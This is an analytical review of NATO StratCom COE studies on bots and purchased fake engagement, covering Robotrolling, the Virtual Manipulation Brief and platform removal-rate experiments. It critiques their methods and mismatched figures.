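The Centre later estimated that bots also wrote 41% of the posts about NATO in the region on VK in mid-2020, but only 15% in the months before the 2022 invasion. During those months, the number of such posts on VK rose by half, to 86,000, while pro-Kremlin accounts were unusually quiet on Russian-language Twitter. Fredheim and Martha Stolze thought that propagandists might have prioritised audiences at home. Even in hindsight, they found too little bot activity to signal an invasion, and they wrote that monitoring Twitter had "added little". Troop movements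 and Putin's own statements had been better warnings.

### The Virtual Manipulation Brief

The Virtual Manipulation Brief, which the Centre launched in October 2022, also covers Russian messaging about NATO in general and campaigns against Ukraine. The Centre invited tenders for a supplier to collect and process the data, do the research and compile the reports, a much larger role than a contractor would have in a project run by the Centre's staff. Bidders had to show experience of analysing social media data at scale.

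The contractor is clearer for some editions than for others. Markolo's *Publications* lists the 2022 edition and both 2023 editions, which suggests that Fredheim continued the work through his consultancy after leaving the Centre. But the list includes no mention of a contract, and it may include work he did under other arrangements.

Osavul, a company that sells AI software for detecting information threats, prepared NATO StratCom COE's *Hijacking Reality* (2024), according to the imprint page. It used its own proprietary tool, and two project managers oversaw the work. The introduction describes this as a partnership and praises Osavul's technology, so the brief partly advertised the product that had produced its findings.

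Osavul gathered messages about NATO from Telegram, Facebook, X, TikTok, YouTube and VK between November 2023 and early May 2024. To find bots, it looked for groups of suspiciously similar comments and then examined the accounts behind them for abnormal posting patterns or signs of a network. *Robotrolling* had classified the accounts in a keyword sample, so one method could easily count a lone bot that copies headlines while the other missed it. Osavul's figures were lower than *Robotrolling*'s for X and slightly higher for VK.

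| Automated posts, reposts and comments about NATO | May–Oct 2023 | Nov 2023–May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| X, English | 12% | 7% |
| X, Russian | 24% | 15% |
| VK, Russian | 36% | 38% |

According to a footnote, changes to data collection and bot detection "may result in minor variations" from earlier periods. Nobody can tell how large those variations are without rerunning the old data. The apparent fall of 9 percentage points in Russian-language automation on X could reflect fewer bots, a different detector or both.

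In 2023 Twitter, which became X that July, began charging for most uses of its API. This made it more expensive for a small research team to collect tweets and probably made a supplier with its own database more attractive. Osavul does not explain in its account of its method whether it obtained posts from X through the API, by scraping or from another vendor. Outsiders would need to know this to judge which posts might be missing.

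In the brief's other main finding, Osavul identified 17 coordinated groups across 344 sources, mostly on Telegram and X. The largest group that it described in detail had 130 Telegram channels and 13 websites, and used language models to produce filler text around copied political news. Its reach was modest, with 4,675 Telegram subscribers and about 50,000 website visits a month. On X, Osavul found AI-written comments by searching for posts that contained a language model's refusal message, and then read the other posts from the same accounts. This is a clever way to catch operators who don't check what they post, but it can't measure how many operators are more careful.

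*Virtual Manipulation Brief 2025* (Bergmanis-Korats, Vecmanis and colleagues, 2025) changed the measure again. It lists four people and no company as authors. Two of them had also worked on the 2024 edition, Gundars Bergmanis-Korats as a project manager and Marija Isupova as a contributor. In its summary, NATO StratCom COE describes a complete redesign of data collection and processing, an expansion from two platforms to ten, and a new baseline for future work. About 7.9% of the interactions in the new data showed statistical signs of coordination. Bursts of Kremlin-aligned messages were about twice as frequent as pro-Western ones, and about three times as frequent among posts that appeared on more than one platform.

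The 7.9% figure does not show a decline from the earlier 70%, because it is a share of interactions rather than accounts, covers the EU and the United States as well as NATO and Ukraine, and measures coordination rather than automation. Human volunteers can coordinate by agreeing to post the same slogan at the same hour, and a news bot can post automatically without coordinating with anyone. The comparison between Kremlin-aligned and pro-Western bursts has the advantage that both figures come from the same data, but it still depends on which accounts and topics the researchers chose to follow. Researchers who started with known Russian outlets would tend to find more Russian bursts.

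## Buying fake engagement to test the platforms

In the Centre's experiments with purchased engagement, researchers buy likes, comments, shares, views or followers, record the accounts that deliver them, and see how many the platforms remove. Unlike *Robotrolling*, these experiments do not need an algorithm to identify suspect accounts. Two analytics firms with roots in Kharkiv, Ukraine, did much of the practical work, starting with a study of the sellers.

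### The market study of 2018

Singularex, a social media analytics company, did the research for NATO StratCom COE's *The Black Market for Social Media Manipulation* (2018), which appeared in the same series as the Oxford reports. The Centre named itself as the author and called the project a "joint venture".

The researchers looked for *manipulation service providers*, businesses that sell inauthentic engagement. They found no market for sophisticated influence operations on the dark web, which people can visit only with special software, although they had expected to find the most advanced providers there. Prices there were also higher. Most sellers had no reason to hide, since the trade was legal in most countries, and some advertised on Google and Bing.

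The cheapest likes and comments came from automatically registered accounts without a picture or any posts. The most expensive came from accounts at least a year old, with real friends and manually written comments. Some of these accounts belonged to real people whose passwords had leaked. A poor service could still cost as much as a good one.

NATO StratCom COE also concluded that Russian businesses dominated the market, because virtually all the major software and infrastructure providers the team identified were Russian. The report does not list these providers or explain how Singularex searched for them, so a search in Chinese or Portuguese might have given a different result. Later purchases gave the claim some support. Different European sellers often delivered engagement from the same accounts, many of Russian or Ukrainian origin, which suggests that the sellers were reselling someone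 else's product.

### How the experiments work

In *Falling Behind*, Bay and Fredheim (2019) used this market to test the platforms because they had no access to the platforms' own data. Singularex did the research for that round and for Bay, Dek and colleagues' *Social Media Manipulation 2020* (2020). Trementum, which gave its locations as Kharkiv, Kyiv and Cambridge, worked on the 2021, 2024 and 2025 rounds. Anton Dek co-wrote both the 2020 report and Fredheim, Bay and colleagues' *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, but the credits do not show whether the two firms are connected.

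The researchers publish trivial posts from accounts they have created, buy a set amount of engagement, and check how much remains over several weeks. They then report a sample of the accounts to see whether the platforms act. In 2019 they also bought likes and comments on old, apolitical posts by three European commissioners, and found no consistent sign that platforms protected verified accounts better. According to NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 4/2020* (2020), the following year's experiment showed that US senators' accounts were still easy to manipulate during an election period.

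Buying engagement gave Bay and Fredheim a list of accounts known to have taken part in manipulation, but they could not be certain that all of them were fake. The 2018 study found that some providers pay real people for clicks, run exchanges where users trade likes, or use malware that acts without the account owner's permission. Deleting the account of someone with an infected laptop would be the wrong response, so even an ideal platform might not reach a 100% *removal rate*, the share of identified accounts or purchased engagement removed by a set time.

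The method cannot measure political effect, because the researchers choose dull posts and try to keep real users away from them. It also cannot show how many fake accounts a platform has, because a provider uses only some of its accounts for any order and the researchers see only the providers they pay. It reveals little about state operations either. Bay and Fredheim (2022) acknowledged in *Social Media Manipulation 2021/2022* that governments are more likely to maintain their own capability than to rely on commercial sellers.

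### The rounds of 2021 and 2025

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Trementum Analytics (research and data analysis) | Trementum Research (experiment) |
| Platforms | Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube, TikTok, VK | The same six and Bluesky |
| Providers | 3, all Russian | 10, from several regions |
| Posts | 46 | 126 |
| Stated cost | €279 | €252 |
| Comments, likes and shares | 21,052 | 71,392 |
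| Views | 93,009 | 27,653 |
| Accounts identified | 9,846 | 30,011 |

In 2021, more than 96% of the purchased engagement was still online after four weeks. Views made up 82% of the total and almost never disappeared. Without them, the figure was just over 86%. Bay and Fredheim also averaged the six platforms' rates, which gave 92%, and said that a buyer of 1,000 likes could expect to keep 920. But the average combines likes with views, comments and shares, so it does not measure how many likes remain.

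The best-known result from 2025 is about account removal. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) found that platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the identified accounts after five weeks. This figure can't be compared directly with the 96%, because a platform can delete an account and leave its comments in place, as VK does. It is an unweighted average of seven platform rates, and the paper doesn't give the number of accounts found on each platform, so it doesn't show that half of the 30,011 accounts were removed.

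The table shows removal rates for accounts and engagement. The account figures for 2021 and 2024 come from *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024).

| Platform | Accounts, 2021 | Accounts, 2024 | Accounts, 2025 | Engagement, 2021 | Engagement, 2024 | Engagement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4% | 25% | 39% | 1% | 7% | 21% |
| Instagram | 7% | 10% | 22% | 4% | 1% | 16% |
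| TikTok | 2% | 3% | 4% | 15% | 0% | 17% or 32% |
| Twitter/X | 55% | 50% | 82% | 17% | 38% | 57% |
| VK | 71% | 2% | 96% | 0% | 1% | 30% |
| YouTube | 0% | 2% | 55% | 8% | 21% | 44% |
| Bluesky | – | – | 55% | – | – | 0% |

Every platform tested in both 2024 and 2025 removed a larger share of accounts in 2025, but the authors slightly exaggerate the overall rise. They compare 50.4% with about 20% in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024, although the earlier reports gave 25%, 16% and 15%. The lower figures match the sum of six platform rates divided by seven, so the authors probably counted Bluesky as zero in years when they had not tested it. In 2024, for example, the six rates add up to 92, which gives 15% when divided by six and 13% when divided by seven.

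On the same six platforms, the average rose from 15% in 2024 to just under 50% in 2025. Much of the increase came from VK, which went from 2% to 96%. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues thought VK's rise might fit with wider efforts to strengthen digital control, but said the experiment could not establish the cause. The average for the other five platforms still improved, from 18% to 40%.

### What else changed between rounds

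Some of that improvement may come from a change in the experiment, because in 2025 the researchers checked the accounts after five weeks instead of four. In 2021, Twitter took 25 days to remove half of the identified accounts. If it had kept removing the same share of the remaining accounts each day, it would have removed 54% after four weeks and 62% after five, without any change in its defences.

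The providers also changed, numbering sixteen in 2019, three in 2021, six in 2024 and ten in 2025. In 2019, Bay and Fredheim concluded from their test on the commissioners' posts that the quality of the provider usually mattered more than the platform. If that is right, a change of providers alone could raise or lower the removal rates, and could also affect delivery. The share of orders that arrived within 72 hours fell from about 96% in 2024 to 76.5% in 2025, which the researchers interpret as a sign of better detection, although a backlog of orders at a provider would have the same effect.

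Purchases were also larger in 2025, when the researchers received about 570 items per post, excluding views, compared with about 360 in 2024. If platforms react more readily to larger bursts of activity, they would have removed more in 2025 even under the same rules. Replacement likes could have the opposite effect and make a platform look less active than it was. At least one provider in 2019 promised to replace any engagement that a platform removed, so a count of likes after four weeks might include new ones.

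The Centre could reduce these problems by placing an identical order with the same few providers in every round and reporting those results separately. For now, comparisons between platforms within a round are more reliable than the trend for any one platform, though a provider may still be better at manipulating some platforms than others.

### Figures that do not match

According to the text of the 2025 report, 83.13% of the engagement purchased on TikTok was still active after four weeks, but the figure in the table is 68.13%. The text describes TikTok and Instagram as weaker performers than Facebook and VK, which fits only the higher figure. The table may therefore contain a typing error, but only the underlying data could confirm this. TikTok would rank third of the seven platforms on one figure and fifth on the other. The choice of figure has less effect on the average across the six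 older platforms, where either 67% or 69% of the engagement remained, down from 92.5% in 2021.

The cost of the main experiment is unclear. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give €252 as the price of the engagement on ordinary posts, but their summary gives the same sum as the price of a separate advertising test. The main text breaks the cost of that test into €130 for advertisements and €121 for fake comments, a total of €251, so the €252 probably refers to the advertising test. If so, the report does not give the cost of the main experiment. The ten payments that investigators tried to trace came to about $230, which is less than €252 and does not match either test.

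Two other totals look odd, though both may be coincidences. The researchers report almost the same number of comments on ordinary posts (17,553) as on advertisements (17,442), and the 16,025 shares in 2025 equal the comments, likes and shares of 2024 added together. These oddities don't undermine the finding that manipulation is cheap, but the figures aren't reliable enough to calculate a price per like or compare it with 2021.

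In the advertising test, the researchers used fake accounts to advertise AI-generated posts on five platforms and expected the views and likes to come naturally. Most of the 206,234 views therefore probably came from real people who saw an advertisement, whereas in 2021 the researchers had tried to avoid any contact with real users. They bought only the comments. After 72 hours, the comments present amounted to 340% of the number ordered on Instagram, about 25% on X, 21% on YouTube, less than 1% on Facebook and none on TikTok. TikTok may have blocked the comments, or the seller may have failed to send them.

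### Who did what in the 2025 report

For the report, Trementum Research bought the fake engagement, Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced the payments, and Cyabra, which sells software for detecting fake accounts and disinformation, analysed more advanced bots.

The imprint names Gundars Bergmanis-Korāts, Tetiana Haiduchyk and Bohdan Smolts as authors but doesn't give their employers. Bergmanis-Korāts, who managed this project and the Centre's 2024 Virtual Manipulation Brief, probably works for the Centre. The Centre's LinkedIn announcement, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), has "Trementum Research" on a line below the three names, which could be an affiliation or a separate credit. Haiduchyk has been involved for some time, since a library catalogue lists her and Dek as co-authors of *Social Media Manipulation 2021/2022*, although the Centre's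 own PDF names only Bay and Fredheim. The 2024 imprint lists "Bohdan Smolts, Cyber Department of the Security Service of Ukraine" among the contributors, which could mean one contributor or two. It is unclear from these credits whether the people who ran the experiment also wrote the conclusions.

The researchers paid ten providers in cryptocurrency on a single day. The Financial Intelligence Unit could trace four of the payments from end to end because the money went straight to an address the provider appeared to use. The other six passed through payment services that pool many customers' funds, and the public transaction record does not show what happens inside the pool.

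The four addresses had received about $433,000 in total since the providers first used them. One, labelled RU1, received $265,261 between September 2023 and October 2025. The providers' actual revenue from selling likes could be higher, because a provider can have many addresses, or lower, because some of this money may have come from other activity. Software linked two of the addresses to providers. The investigators linked the other two, including RU1, using the purchase itself and the pattern of payments.

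RU1 used an address at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. If RU1's operator is Russian, as an unnamed expert suggested, and an EU-regulated part of Binance held the wallet, the exchange may have breached EU sanctions. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues say neither condition has been confirmed. This is probably the most useful new part of the report, because the purchases gave investigators a starting point that studying posts would not.

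Cyabra reported that newer fake accounts do more than boost one another's posts. They also use AI to write relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers who already have an audience. The company compared archived accounts and its 2018–2023 data on older bots with 2024–2025 data from X, Facebook, TikTok and VK. Its analysts then reviewed the results by hand.

In the one worked case, Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles that discussed the entry of Russian drones into Polish airspace in September 2025, and classified 22% of them, about 800, as inauthentic. Cyabra says this is far above typical levels but does not say what those levels are. It also does not publish the accounts, the size of the comparison data, an error rate or the test it used to decide whether a comment was AI-written. An outsider could collect posts about the drones but could not check Cyabra's classifications.

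The comparison may also be skewed by how Cyabra chose its older accounts, which it describes as repetitive, uniform and centrally controlled. If it chose them because they behaved like spam, newer accounts would look more sophisticated almost by definition. Cyabra also has a commercial interest in the result, much as Osavul did in the 2024 brief. Customers have more reason to buy advanced detection software if simple methods no longer work, and the report recommends behavioural detection and the mapping of whole conversations. The finding is plausible, since language models make such comments easy to write, but the purchases do not confirm it because they tested ordinary commercial amplification.

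### Are the purchases too small to matter?

Platforms told the researchers that they prioritize content likely to have a large effect or cause harm. They said that a few hundred likes on a trivial post fall below their thresholds, but that they would catch a larger operation. They also argued that the experiments cannot measure how well platforms limit the reach of manipulation.

Bay and Fredheim agreed that they could not run a large campaign to test the claim, and said they worried more about state operations than about low-level spam. But they replied that manipulators have adapted by spreading their activity over more time, accounts and posts. Commercial sellers also use the same techniques as political operators and sometimes serve them. A platform that wants to catch sophisticated manipulation should be able to catch the primitive kind first.

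The researchers' better argument, from 2019, concerns the accounts that deliver the fake engagement. An order may be tiny, but these accounts also work for other customers, and most of them stayed active throughout the test. A threshold for acting on individual posts does not explain why a platform leaves such accounts alone. The removal rates for accounts are therefore better evidence against the platforms than the number of fake likes left on a trivial post.

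This argument depends on what else the accounts were doing. In 2019, Bay and Fredheim estimated that more than 90% of purchased engagement was commercial, although the accounts had also engaged with 721 political pages and 52 government ones. In 2025, the researchers found accounts on four platforms that promoted Chinese military strength, and suggested that demand for such content might be growing. That is less certain, because bot farms also make new accounts follow pages and like posts to look human, as Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk explained in 2024. If an account follows a Chinese state news page, someone may have paid for the follow, or the account may only be trying to look human.

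The researchers have not fully answered the platforms' point about reach. A platform might leave fake likes visible but ignore them when it decides which posts to recommend, and the researchers could not see this from outside. Twitter said the manipulated posts in 2021 had attracted little or no genuine engagement. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had designed the posts to attract none. Twitter also said it had since removed 90% of the accounts involved, but by then it had received a sample of the manipulated content.

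The 2024 report moved closer to the platforms' position. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk wrote that their experiment had probably escaped detection because it was small. They saw this as a weakness others could exploit by splitting a large campaign into small ones, and noted that X had removed much of the same kind of activity. TikTok's response to the 2025 round is consistent with this explanation. It removed the fake engagement from the posts the researchers had shown it, but similar engagement stayed on posts they had not shown it.
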